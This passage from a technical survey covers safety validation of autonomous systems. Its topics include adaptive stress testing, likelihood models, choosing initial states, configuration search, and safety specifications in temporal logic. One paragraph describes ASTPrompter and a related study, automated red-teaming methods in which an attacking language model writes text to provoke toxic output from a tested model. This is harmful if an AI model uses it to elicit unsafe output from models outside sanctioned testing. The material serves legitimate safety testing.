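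Longer steps reduce the number of sequences but also rule out quick changes of behaviour. If the walker in the robot example had to keep each choice for two time steps, only nine sequences would remain. One of them (wait, wait, toward, toward) would end in a collision. If it had to keep one choice for the whole run, there would be three sequences and no collision. The best step length is hard to know in advance, so Corso and colleagues describe a method that searches for it too. An outer search chooses the number of steps, and an inner search looks for the most dangerous sequence of that length. The method improved results on some problems.

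The *horizon* is the maximum length of a run. In the robot example, a run of three steps could never produce a collision, because the robot needs four steps to reach the walker's cell. In the robot cell, the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and can cover at most about 2.6 metres in a run, so the search can miss a hazard if the worker starts too far away. Lee and colleagues set a limit of 50 one-second steps, and one of their near collisions happened at 50 seconds. The search could not have found any that took slightly longer.

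Testers can avoid the growth in the number of sequences by varying only how each run starts, but the test agent then can't respond to what the system under test does.

### Keeping the behaviour plausible

Testing with a small set of actions can miss hazards, while a large set can produce failures that would never happen in reality. Suppose the walker can also run, moving two steps toward the line in one time step, or one step if it is already next to the line.

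| Walker's possible actions | Sequences | Sequences that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Toward | 1 | 0 |
| Wait, toward | 16 | 3 |
| Wait, toward, back | 81 | 6 |
| Wait, toward, back, run | 256 | 40 |

Suppose engineers then make the robot also wait when the walker is one step from the line. This prevents 30 of the 40 collisions, including all six that were possible before the walker could run. In the other ten, the walker is two steps away when the robot decides to move and then runs into its path. If no real person could move that fast, these ten are false alarms. Letting the walker run has also tripled the number of sequences to search.

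Early tests of ship collision avoidance had a similar problem. The test agent set the other ship's accelerations at short, regular intervals, and that ship often changed course abruptly or kept steering straight at the ship under test. The newer test replaces accelerations with waypoints, points the ship must pass on the way to its destination. The test agent chooses a new waypoint only when its ship comes within 300 metres of the current one. Each waypoint must take the ship forward and turn it by no more than 30°. The agent can set at most five waypoints per ship, so with two ships it makes at most ten decisions in a run.

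These are *hard limits*, which the test agent can't break regardless of the reward. The ship test also uses a *penalty*, which lowers the reward when successive turns differ sharply. The penalty is based on a bell-shaped distribution that makes small changes more likely than large ones, and its weight increases as the ship uses up its waypoints.

A penalty discourages behaviour but doesn't rule it out. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, even a very unlikely failure earns more reward than a run with no failure. The search therefore favours likely failures when it finds several, but it will return an absurd one if it finds nothing else. A hard limit prevents this but may also exclude behaviour that could really happen. The ship test, for example, can't reveal a collision that requires a 40° turn at a waypoint.

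Hard limits are best for physically impossible behaviour, such as a pedestrian moving as fast as a car, while penalties are better for behaviour that is unusual but does happen. Corso and colleagues mention a driving test that penalises test actions that break a set of rules, which can encourage the other cars to obey traffic laws. A hard limit would be a mistake there, because a self-driving car will meet drivers who break the law.

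### Building the likelihood model

Testers can build a likelihood model from data or from expert judgement. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of how pilots fly, which other researchers had derived from radar records of the whole US airspace. Without such data, experts may choose a distribution and set its spread by hand.

That choice can change which failure the search finds. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested a car at a crosswalk with two versions of the model. The errors in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in the first version and 1 metre in the second. Relative to an error of zero, an error of 1 metre in one direction has a likelihood of exp(−5²/2), or about 0.000004, in the first version and exp(−1²/2), or about 0.61, in the second. With the larger noise, the method found a failure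 in which measurement errors made the car misjudge where the pedestrian was. An engineer who saw this result might start by improving the sensors, even if the real sensors were much more accurate than the model assumed.

Assumptions about how each step depends on the previous one also matter. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. The walker's likelihood model includes the same assumption, but real people often continue what they are doing. Suppose the walker's first action has the same probabilities as before, but at each later step the walker repeats its last action with probability 0.8 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.1. The state must then include the last action.

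| Sequence that ends in a collision | Independent actions | Actions that tend to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait, toward, toward | 0.0064 | 0.0512 |
| Toward, wait, wait, toward (run A) | 0.0064 | 0.0008 |
| Back, toward, toward, toward | 0.0001 | 0.0064 |

Under the first model, run A is far more likely than the sequence that begins with a step back, but under the second it is only an eighth as likely. A tester who wrongly assumed independence could spend time on run A before looking at a much more common failure.

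Even with an accurate model, a search can misrank failures if it replaces the likelihood with something simpler. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) and *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) both use the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose. For an action a with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the components of the action vary and how they vary together, it is

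M(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

If the actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed covariance matrix, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus M²/2, where M is the action's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* subtracts M itself from the reward, which ranks runs differently. Suppose one three-step run has a single action at a distance of 3 and two at the mean, while another has three actions at a distance of 1. Both runs receive a total penalty of 3. But the sum of M²/2 is 4.5 in the first run and 1.5 in the second, so the second is about 20 times as likely (e³). The penalty therefore leads the search to use one extreme action in place of several mild ones too often.

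When the system under test is a language model, the test action is a piece of text. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) take the text so far as the state s. The test agent, which is another language model, adds a continuation a, and the tested model then produces the text s′. The reward is αR(s′) + ζR(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s)/len(a). R is a safety classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how unsafe the text is, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The term p(a | s) is the probability that the tested model itself would have written the continuation. Its logarithm is divided by the length of the continuation so that long continuations are not penalised for their length. A larger γ favours ordinary text over text that provokes the most harmful output. But users would not always be likely to write the same text as the model. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) uses a language model to rephrase existing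 prompts to provoke toxic answers, and checks plausibility by asking people whether the new prompts seem natural.

### Changing the world or what the policy observes

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) divides disturbances into those that affect a policy's observations, its actions or its environment, and gives each a probability. The type of disturbance affects how to interpret a failure. If the test agent moves a pedestrian, the simulator calculates what follows, and the policy sees a situation that its model of the world allows. The world stays the same if the test agent alters only the observation, so the policy reacts to something that isn't there.

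In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) object that attacks on a policy's states or actions often create unrealistic situations. They call a run valid if every state in it can be reached from the initial state under the environment's rules. In the robot example, the walker can be at most five steps from the line after three time steps. Suppose the walker is then on the line, but the test agent makes the robot see it six steps away, so the robot drives into the occupied cell. The true states of this run are all reachable, but the robot responded to a state that could not have occurred.

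The robot could have the same collision in use if the real sensor sometimes makes errors that large. Otherwise, the collision is an artefact of the test. The objection is therefore strongest against tests that allow arbitrary changes to the observation. It is weaker against the crosswalk tests, provided that the likelihood model they draw sensor errors from matches the real sensor.

Changes to the world can be unrealistic too. A tester who overwrites the simulator's state could move the walker from five steps away onto the line in one time step, which the walker's normal actions could not do.

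Zolfagharian and colleagues also object that such attacks mainly test robustness, meaning how well a policy copes with disturbances, rather than whether it meets its safety requirements. The attack in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), for example, alters the environment so that a policy chooses a different action from the one it originally took. The new action may still be safe, as when the robot stops for no reason. The attack also works from recorded runs and ignores any further effects a change might set off. To find out whether the new action causes an accident, a tester would have to continue the run in the simulator and check it against the safety specification.

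## Choosing the initial states

Whether a sequence of test actions causes an accident can depend on the starting position. The six-part definition has a single initial state, s₀, and the walker has started two steps from the line in every run of the robot example so far. The table shows what changes if the walker starts one step closer or further away.

| Walker's starting distance | Sequences that end in a collision (of 81) | Probability of the likeliest collision | Failure probability |
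|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0512 | 0.0561 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0064 | 0.0195 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |

When the walker starts one step from the line, the most likely collision requires only three waits and one step onto the line, and the walker waits most of the time. When it starts three steps away, it has to step toward the line in three of the four time steps. A tester who chose the closest start would expect about one collision in 18 runs, compared with about one in 420 from the furthest start.

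### Fixed starts and distributions

A single fixed initial state is enough for investigating one known situation, such as an accident that engineers want to reconstruct. Testing from that state alone misses any failure that requires a different one. Adding a few initial states by hand helps, but people tend to choose situations they already suspect will cause failures.

Testers can also spread the starts over a grid, but the number of grid points grows quickly. In a 2019 experiment, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* uses five numbers to describe the start of a crosswalk test: the pedestrian's position in two directions and speed, and the car's position and speed. Splitting each range into two parts gives 2⁵ = 32 regions, and splitting it into three gives 243. The researchers trained a separate test agent at the centre of each of the 32 regions. The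 most likely collision in the experiment did not start at any of those 32 points.

A distribution over starts adds information about how often each one occurs. The overall failure probability is then an average over the starts:

P_fail = Σ p(s₀) × P_fail(s₀).

Suppose observations of the crossing show that walkers start one step away in 10% of runs, two steps away in 30% and three steps away in 60%. The overall probability of a collision is then 0.1 × 0.0561 + 0.3 × 0.0195 + 0.6 × 0.0024 = 0.0129. A tester who lacked these data and treated the three starts as equally likely would get 0.0260, about twice as high.

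The distribution also affects which failure is most likely. With these shares, the most likely collision starting one step away has an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.0512 = 0.0051, compared with 0.3 × 0.0064 = 0.0019 for the most likely one starting two steps away. If only 1% of walkers started one step away, the first probability would fall to 0.0005, and the most likely failure would start two steps away.

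Initial states sampled from data can miss rare situations, as randomly chosen seeds can. A state that starts one run in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the failure probability, but it could be the only initial state that leads to a particular failure. The data may also be out of date. For example, records made before a robot arrived can't show whether people will stand in different places once it is there.

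### One test agent for many starts

The crosswalk study also trained a single test agent for the whole range of initial states. Each training run began from a random initial state, with the car between about 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 8 to 14 metres per second. At every time step, the test agent's network received the five numbers that defined the initial state and the agent's previous action. Similar initial states usually call for similar test actions, so training on one also helps with others like it.

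The researchers scored each collision by adding up how unusual its test actions were, so a lower score means milder disturbances. The best collision from the 32 separately trained agents scored 125.5. The single agent's best score was 98.9 when it started from the same 32 points and 91.7 when it could start anywhere in the 32 regions. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching better from the same starting points, and a smaller part came from covering more starting points.

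The single agent was less dependable at individual points, causing a collision from 25 of the 32 centres, while the separately trained agents did so from 30. But it found collisions in all 32 regions when the researchers let it try several starts in each and kept the best result. If such an agent finds no collision from a particular start, a tester should therefore train a dedicated agent there before concluding that the start is safe.

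### Searching over configurations

Another approach varies only the setup of a run. A *configuration* is a list of numbers that specifies the whole setup, and the test agent doesn't disturb the run afterwards. In one common test, a car has to drive into a target parking space. The configuration specifies which of 20 spaces is the target, where the car starts, which way it faces and which spaces are occupied.

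Not intervening in the environment after the policy's first action keeps the search small and, according to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, makes the scenario more authentic.

But some failures require a change of behaviour during the run. Suppose a configuration sets the walker's starting distance, from one to five steps, and has the walker either wait, walk toward the line or walk away from it for the whole run. Only one of these 15 configurations causes a collision, in which the walker starts four steps away, walks toward the line and steps onto it just as the robot drives in. All 17 collisions in the earlier table require the walker to change behaviour partway through, so a configuration search would miss all of them.

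### Predicting failures from the training log

Most work on configuration search tries to reduce the number of simulations. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an influential early example, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. From random starts, the median policy fell only once in about 110,000 runs. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs, and a tester using random starts would have needed more than that to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

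Their solution was to learn from the policy's earlier mistakes. A policy fails often at the beginning of training, so the training log contains many more failures than the finished policy would produce. Uesato's team trained a neural network on this log to predict the probability of failure f(x, θ), where x is the initial state and θ describes the policy at that point in training. The search then works as follows:

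1. Draw a batch of starts from the normal distribution.
2. Use the network to predict how likely the final policy is to fail from each one.
3. Run the simulation only from the start with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the policy fails.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in related ways. In the simplest case, f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the weakness of the policy. The network can learn g from the weak versions. It may estimate h badly for the final policy, but the error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of the starts doesn't change.

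For example, suppose early in training the robot had not yet learned to stop for the walker. It would have collided in four of the 15 configurations, those in which the walker starts one to four steps away and walks toward the line. The finished robot fails in only one of these four. A tester who tries the four recorded failures would find the remaining one in at most four runs, but would not find a fault that the robot picked up late in training.

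In the median case, the method found a fall after 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where the configuration was the shape of the track, it found a crash after 5 runs instead of 1,000. With the predictor's training time included, the search was 61 times as fast as random testing for the humanoid and 27 times as fast for the car. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling, which reduced the number of runs needed for a reliable estimate of the humanoid's failure probability from 510,000 to 15,000.

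*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) replaced the random batches with a directed search. Its tool, INDAGO, trains a classifier on the configuration and outcome of each training run. It then changes a configuration step by step to increase the predicted probability of failure. One version calculates which number in the configuration, such as the direction the car faces, most affects the prediction, and changes it. Another uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the most promising configurations. INDAGO runs only the final candidates in the simulator.

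INDAGO found 50% more failures than the 2018 sampling method across a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO by also rewarding the search for finding configurations that differ from each other.

### Trying the hardest tasks first

A training log isn't always available. The reward-guided methods mentioned earlier don't need one, because they treat a low reward as a sign that the run was close to failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests this idea on four policies that rarely fail (56 to 226 failures in 100,000 random starts). It compares reward-guided methods with its own method, Prior Random Testing, which uses neither rewards nor a log.

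In Prior Random Testing, the tester first works out from the task which initial states should be hardest. For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, these are the states at the ends of each range, with the cart far from the centre and the pole already tilted and moving. For an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to leave a valley, the hardest initial state should be at rest at the bottom.

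A policy can pass a hard task and still fail an easier one, so the method also spreads its tests out. Suppose one of the starting numbers ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at or near 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while the midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest. This rule favours the ends of a range. If the hardest starts are in the middle, as in the valley task, the tester remaps the range so that the early tests fall there instead. For a configuration with several numbers, the method picks them one at a time and each time considers only the earlier tests close to the values already chosen.

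The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure. MDPFuzz is one of the reward-guided methods.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random starts | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Leaving a valley | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Walking humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random starts did. MDPFuzz beat random starts only in the valley task, because low rewards surround the failures there and lead the search to them. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500, so the reward doesn't distinguish an easy success from a narrow one. In the landing task, some safe starts near the middle of the range earn low rewards and lead the search away from the real failures. The reward can guide the search even when failures are rare, as they were for all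 four policies, provided it still falls as the policy gets closer to failing.

In the valley task, the tester's guess was slightly wrong. The failures were to the right of the lowest point, so Prior Random Testing ran many tests in the wrong place. But MDPFuzz's figure of 96 leaves out 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. On the humanoid, the advantage of Prior Random Testing over two other reward-guided methods was small enough to be due to chance.

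### Imagining the run before simulating it

INDAGO's classifier predicts the outcome directly from the configuration, without using what happened during the training runs. *DreamTest*, also from 2026, uses the full record of each run. It trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops one step at a time. Given a configuration, the network predicts the policy's first action, the state that follows, the next action and so on. It needs neither the simulator nor the policy, because it has learned to imitate both.

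At each step t of an imagined run, the network estimates the probability e_t that the run ends there and the probability y_t that such an ending would be a failure. The run's score is the sum of e_t × y_t over all steps. For example, if an imagined run has a 30% chance of ending at step 3 and a 70% chance of ending at step 4, with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, its score is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. The method imagines several runs for each configuration and averages their scores. These scores are not accurate probabilities, because the training data contained extra copies of failed runs, but only their order matters for the search.

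Imagining the run helps most when the outcome depends on what the policy does along the way. The researchers removed this step and predicted failures directly from the network's representation of the configuration. The score for how well the predictions rank failures above successes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 for DonkeyCar, a camera-guided car, and from 0.156 to 0.121 for the parking task. It barely changed for a humanoid that had to stay upright, from 0.210 to 0.205. The humanoid's configuration describes its initial posture and movement, which may largely decide whether it falls.

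The researchers then used each method to propose 50 configurations per task and ran all of them in the simulator. The table shows how many failures were new, meaning they were not already in the training log.

| Task | *DreamTest* with its best search | Best earlier predictor with its best search | Random configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4 or fewer |
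| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | fewer than 1 |

The difference between the two predictors could be due to chance for the humanoid but not for the other tasks. The best search algorithm varied by task. Changing configurations step by step worked best for parking, while ranking 3,000 random candidates worked best for DonkeyCar.

The result for random configurations in the DonkeyCar task is surprisingly low. When the researchers reran roads from the training log with the final policy, the car failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 runs would produce about six failures. The random roads were probably easier on average than those in the log. If so, a method's improvement over random testing depends partly on where the random starts come from.

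No study directly compares the two 2026 methods. Prior Random Testing suits a tester who understands the task but has no training log, while *DreamTest* needs a detailed log and up to an hour to train each of its ten networks.

### Outdated records and known failures

*DreamTest* also identifies two problems in how earlier studies measured success. One is the outdated records in training logs, mentioned earlier. Rerunning the parking configurations with the final policy changed only 2% of the outcomes. But because failures were rare, this was enough to turn more than half of the recorded failures into successes, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

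More than half of the humanoid's recorded failures also disappeared when rerun, as did more than a third of DonkeyCar's. In both tasks, a similar number of recorded successes became failures. Some of these changes may be due to randomness, since the researchers reran each configuration only once. Even so, a predictor that matches the old records well may be predicting the failures of an earlier version of the policy.

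Uesato's team had run into this problem in 2018. They tried rerunning policies from the initial states that had caused failures during training. This often worked much better than random testing, but one of their five humanoid policies no longer failed from any of those states.

The other problem is that many searches start from failures in the log and may return the same ones. In the DonkeyCar task, a genetic algorithm guided by *DreamTest* proposed 50 configurations and produced about 37 failures, 33 of them exact copies of recorded ones. Counting every failure would have overstated this search's success, since only about four were new. The same predictor found 12 new failures when it ranked fresh random candidates.

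This affects how to interpret INDAGO's 50% gain in 2023, because its recommended search starts from recorded failures and its evaluation counted every failure. The newer experiments partly check that gain, since they used INDAGO's classifier but counted only new failures. Step-by-step search found 4.8 failures in the parking task, compared with 2.0 for ranking random candidates. The figures were 5.7 and 4.2 for DonkeyCar, and 10.8 and 11.6 for the humanoid. Step-by-step search was still clearly better for parking but had little or no advantage in the other two tasks.

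Even the count of new failures can be too high, because a configuration counts as new if any of its numbers, rounded to four decimal places, differs from the matching number in a recorded failure. Moving a parked car's starting point by a millimetre could be enough to make a failure count as new, so the researchers also checked whether the failures looked different from one another.

### Starting in the middle of a run

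All these configurations describe the start of a task. A tester can also place the policy in a dangerous situation partway through the task, so the search doesn't have to create that situation first.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) presents a systematic way to find *boundary states*. A state is *bad* if every possible policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it, as when a car is heading for a wall with too little room to brake or turn. A boundary state is not yet bad, but a single wrong action in it can lead to a bad state.

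A search program finds boundary states by playing the task itself. It tries one action after another, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it completes the task. The boundary states are the points on the successful path where it had to back up. A test then replays the recorded actions up to one of these points and hands control to the policy. The policy fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

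In the robot example, a robot in cell 3 with the walker one step from the line is in a boundary state. Waiting keeps it safe, while driving on risks a collision. The robot under test drives on, so it collides in one run out of ten.

Tappler and colleagues applied the method to policies trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. They ran every test ten times because the game and the policies can behave randomly. A policy that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests, while the policy with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. The policy with the most moves did best at the early boundary states, which it had been trained on most. Starting a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed further failures, so testing only from the boundary states can miss some.

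The method finds boundary states only along the path that the search program took, so the tests may miss dangers that a policy would encounter on a different path.

STARLA (Zolfagharian and colleagues, 2022) creates new situations by joining parts of recorded runs. It cuts one run at a chosen state, looks for a similar state in another run and attaches the rest of that run. Two states count as similar if the policy's estimated return for each possible action is nearly the same in both. In the pole-balancing task, this rule sorted about 250,000 states into 1,035 groups. A genetic algorithm then searches for combined runs with a low reward, a high predicted probability of failure or actions that the policy chose with low certainty.

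Two states can have equal value under the policy and still be physically different, so a run made by joining parts of two others may be impossible. For example, the robot drives on from cell 2 whether the walker is three steps from the line or one. If STARLA treated these two states as the same, it could join a run with the walker three steps away to one with the walker one step away. The walker would then move two steps in a single time step.

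STARLA therefore runs its final candidates in the simulator from their initial states. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the combined run, STARLA shows it the state from the combined run instead of the simulator's state. If the policy still doesn't choose the expected action, STARLA discards the run.

With a budget of 5,441 runs in the pole task, STARLA found 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789. With 2,948 runs in a version of the valley task, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. The policy failed in about a third of the random pole runs, partly because its reward did not penalise leaving the track. These results don't show how well STARLA would work on a policy that rarely fails.

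### Whether the start could really occur

A failure is of little use to engineers if it starts from a state the system would never enter. This is especially likely when testers overwrite the simulator's state, but the policy may always avoid even a carefully constructed initial state.

Some researchers respond by restricting the initial states. Uesato and colleagues allow only those drawn from the training distribution. Biagiola and Tonella apply the same constraints to configurations in testing as in training. In the parking task, for example, the target space can't be occupied, and the car can't start so close to parked cars that it has no room to move. These restrictions prevent absurd tests, but they also carry over any gap in the training setup. The tests will never include a car parked across two spaces if training didn't.

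*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* accepts an initial state if at least one sequence of actions completes the task from it. The researchers had changed the ranges of initial states in three of their four tasks, so they also published policies that succeed from every initial state where the tested policies fail. These successes show that the tested policies caused the failures, but a solvable initial state may still never occur in practice.

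STARLA's developers defend showing the policy a substitute state by arguing that real sensors are imprecise and that the substitute is usually similar to the real state. In the pole task, 94% of the substitutes had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the real states, and in the valley task 99% did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because cosine distance compares the proportions between a state's numbers and ignores their size. Multiplying the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed by four would give a distance of zero, yet it would move a cart from 0.5 units off centre to 2 units, close to the 2.4-unit limit where a run counts as a failure. A better check would compare the difference between the two states with the errors that real sensors make.

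Replaying actions from the normal start, as in the Super Mario tests, guarantees that the state is possible under the rules of the game. But the search program chose those actions, and the policy under test might never choose them. Tappler and colleagues hold that a safe policy should cope with any situation it faces, and they exclude states where failure is unavoidable.

In the robot example, this position may go further than a tester wants. Suppose engineers change the robot so that it leaves cell 2 only when the walker is at least three steps from the line. The walker is then at least two steps away when the robot enters cell 3, and the robot drives on before the walker can reach the line, so they never collide in normal operation. But if a test places the robot in cell 3 with the walker one step away, it still drives on and collides in one run out of ten.

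Whether this matters depends on how the robot will be used. If someone might switch it on in cell 3 or push it there by hand, the test has found a real hazard. If neither can happen, engineers could spend time repairing a fault that will never cause an accident. A tester who isn't sure can run a second search from the normal starts, this time for test actions that bring the policy into the chosen state. If the search succeeds, the state is reachable in the simulation, and the tester can use the likelihood model to estimate how often it would occur. If the search fails, the state may still be reachable, because the search can miss a path.

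## Writing the safety specification

Even with a realistic starting state, a safety test needs a rule for deciding whether the run has failed. People usually state this rule in words, such as "the robot must not hit people". A program can't check the rule until someone defines "hit" in quantities the simulator can measure and decides whether a person leaning on a parked robot counts.

### Rules for a single state

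The simplest specification is a yes-or-no function of one state, like Φ in the six-part definition. Huck and colleagues wrote their robot-cell rule against contact with a moving robot as

U = { s | v_R > 0, d_HR = 0 },

where v_R is the robot's speed and d_HR is the distance between human and robot. They also considered rules that allow contact below a chosen speed, or below a chosen force for each part of the body. A force limit is closer to what injures people, but the simulator would have to estimate the force of each impact. They chose the simpler rule to save computing time.

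In the ACAS X tests, a near collision occurs when the horizontal distance d_h between two aircraft is below 500 feet and the vertical distance d_v is below 100 feet. Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically are safe under this rule. If a tester wrote "or" instead of "and", the program would report a near collision whenever one aircraft passed directly over another, even 1,000 feet above it.

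### Rules that need history

Some requirements depend on more than the current moment. Suppose a car may briefly cross a lane marking but must not stay outside its lane for longer than two seconds. A single state shows that the car is outside its lane, but not for how long. The tester can solve this by adding a timer c to the state. At each time step of length Δt, the simulator sets

c′ = c + Δt if the car is outside its lane, and c′ = 0 otherwise.

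The rule "unsafe if c > 2" can then be checked from the current state alone. The timer also helps the test agent, because without it two states that look identical could be one step or twenty steps away from a failure.

A rule about being struck from behind has the same problem. When a person and a robot touch, their positions don't show which of them moved into the other, so the state must also include how each was moving just before contact.

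In the robot example, suppose a run lasts five time steps instead of four and the robot parks when it reaches cell 4. The rule "unsafe in state (4, 0)" now flags 35 of the 243 possible sequences. In 13 of them, the walker steps into the robot after it has parked. If the state also records the robot's previous cell, the tester can require that the robot was in cell 3 one step earlier. The new rule flags only the other 22 sequences, in which the robot drives into cell 4 as the walker steps onto the line.

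### Signal temporal logic

Adding variables by hand becomes awkward when a requirement combines several conditions and deadlines. Testers can instead write a formula that labels a whole trajectory. The most common language for this is *signal temporal logic* (STL). *Video2STL* (2026), a paper on robot learning, credits STL to Maler and Nickovic (2004). A signal is any measured quantity that changes over time, such as a distance or a speed. STL formulas compare signals with numbers and use operators to combine these comparisons.

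| Symbol | Word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ψ | not | ψ is false |
| ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | and | Both are true |
| ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ | or | At least one is true |
| □[a,b] ψ | always | ψ is true at every moment from a to b seconds from now |
| ◇[a,b] ψ | eventually | ψ is true at some moment from a to b seconds from now |
| ψ₁ U[a,b] ψ₂ | until | ψ₂ becomes true from a to b seconds from now, and ψ₁ is true until then |

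Corso and colleagues write the aircraft rule as

□[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100),

which means that the two distances are never below their limits at the same time. They write a requirement to come within 10 feet of a goal in the next 100 seconds as ◇[0,100] (d_goal < 10).

Operators can also go inside one another. Suppose a robot must stop within two seconds whenever a person is less than one metre away. If d is the distance in metres and v is the robot's speed, the formula is

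□( d < 1 → ◇[0,2] (v = 0) ).

The arrow means "if … then", and □ without an interval covers the whole run. The table shows the formula evaluated on a run with one measurement per second.

| Second | d | v | Person within 1 m? | Robot stops within 2 s? | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | no | not needed | yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | yes, at second 3 | yes |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | yes | yes, at second 3 | yes |
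| 3 | 1.3 | 0 | no | not needed | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | yes | no | **no** |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes | run ends too soon | unknown |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | yes | run ends too soon | unknown |

The run violates the formula because the robot is still moving at second 6, two seconds after the person came close at second 4. A simpler state rule, "unsafe if d < 1 and v > 0", would also have flagged seconds 1 and 2, even though the robot was already slowing down and then stopped in time.

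A timer produces the same result as the formula. It starts at zero when a person comes within one metre of the moving robot, keeps running even if the person moves away, and resets when the robot stops. The timer reaches two at second 6.

Here the formula gives only a yes-or-no result. STL can also produce a signed number, called robustness, that measures how far a run is from a violation. A risk metric can use this number.

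### What a single run can show

A *safety property* requires that a bad event never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that a good event eventually happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a paper on checking properties of endless runs, gives the exact definitions, which come from Alpern and Schneider. A finite run can refute a safety property, but it cannot refute a liveness property, because the run can always be continued in a way that satisfies it.

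In run B, for example, the robot was still in cell 3 after four steps because the walker stood in its way. This does not refute the requirement that the robot eventually reaches cell 4, since the walker could leave on the next step. To refute it, a tester needs to show that the robot can be stuck forever in an endless run, which is possible here because the state (3, 0) repeats as long as the walker waits.

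Testers usually avoid this difficulty by setting a deadline. If the robot has to reach cell 4 within four steps, run B violates the requirement. The requirement is then a safety property, and the bad event is missing the deadline. The formula for stopping within two seconds is also a safety property, even though it contains "eventually".

A run without a failure proves much less than a run with one. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a program that checks a safety property while a system is running can report only a violation or an inconclusive result, because the bad event could still happen later. In the five-step version of the robot example, four sequences are safe until the last step, when the robot drives into the walker. A tester can make a pass possible by limiting the property to the length of the run, but that pass doesn't cover anything after the last step.

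A safety test should also record whether the system does its job, because a robot that never moves meets most safety rules. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, evaluates task completion and safety violations independently, since a robot can finish its task and hurt someone on the way.

### Exceptions

In their test of a mobile factory robot, Huck and colleagues counted every collision as unsafe unless a person walked into the stationary robot or ran into the moving robot from behind. They excluded these cases because neither shows a fault in the robot. Without these exceptions, the search could succeed by steering the simulated worker into a stationary robot.

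But an exception for collisions that happen while the robot is standing still can also hide a real fault. Suppose a robot drives into a worker's path and stops a tenth of a second before they touch. A worker walking at 1.5 metres per second covers only 15 centimetres in that time and can't avoid the robot. The exception still excuses the robot because it is standing still at the moment of contact.

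This can happen in the five-step robot example too. The rule that uses the robot's previous cell excuses all 13 cases in which the walker steps into the parked robot. In six of them, the walker was already one step from the line when the robot drove into cell 4, and an engineer might well want the robot to wait then. A narrower exception would excuse the robot only if it had been parked for some minimum time, which requires another timer in the state.

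Testers can check what an exception removes by keeping the excluded failures and examining them separately. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for self-driving software, did this for 200 collisions that it judged were not the fault of the car under test. The other vehicles in these runs replayed recorded movements and could not react. Almost all the collisions (98%) were rear-end collisions, which the car could have caused by braking suddenly. But the car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6% of the 200 cases. When the researchers let the other vehicles react, such collisions became rarer for all four driving programs tested, so many of them were probably a product of the simulation.

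The exception in this test therefore seems mostly justified, but an engineer should look at the 6%, which is about 12 collisions. The braking check would also miss a car that had stopped gently for no reason, and the car was stationary in 10% of the collisions.

### Rules that are too broad, too narrow or wrongly measured

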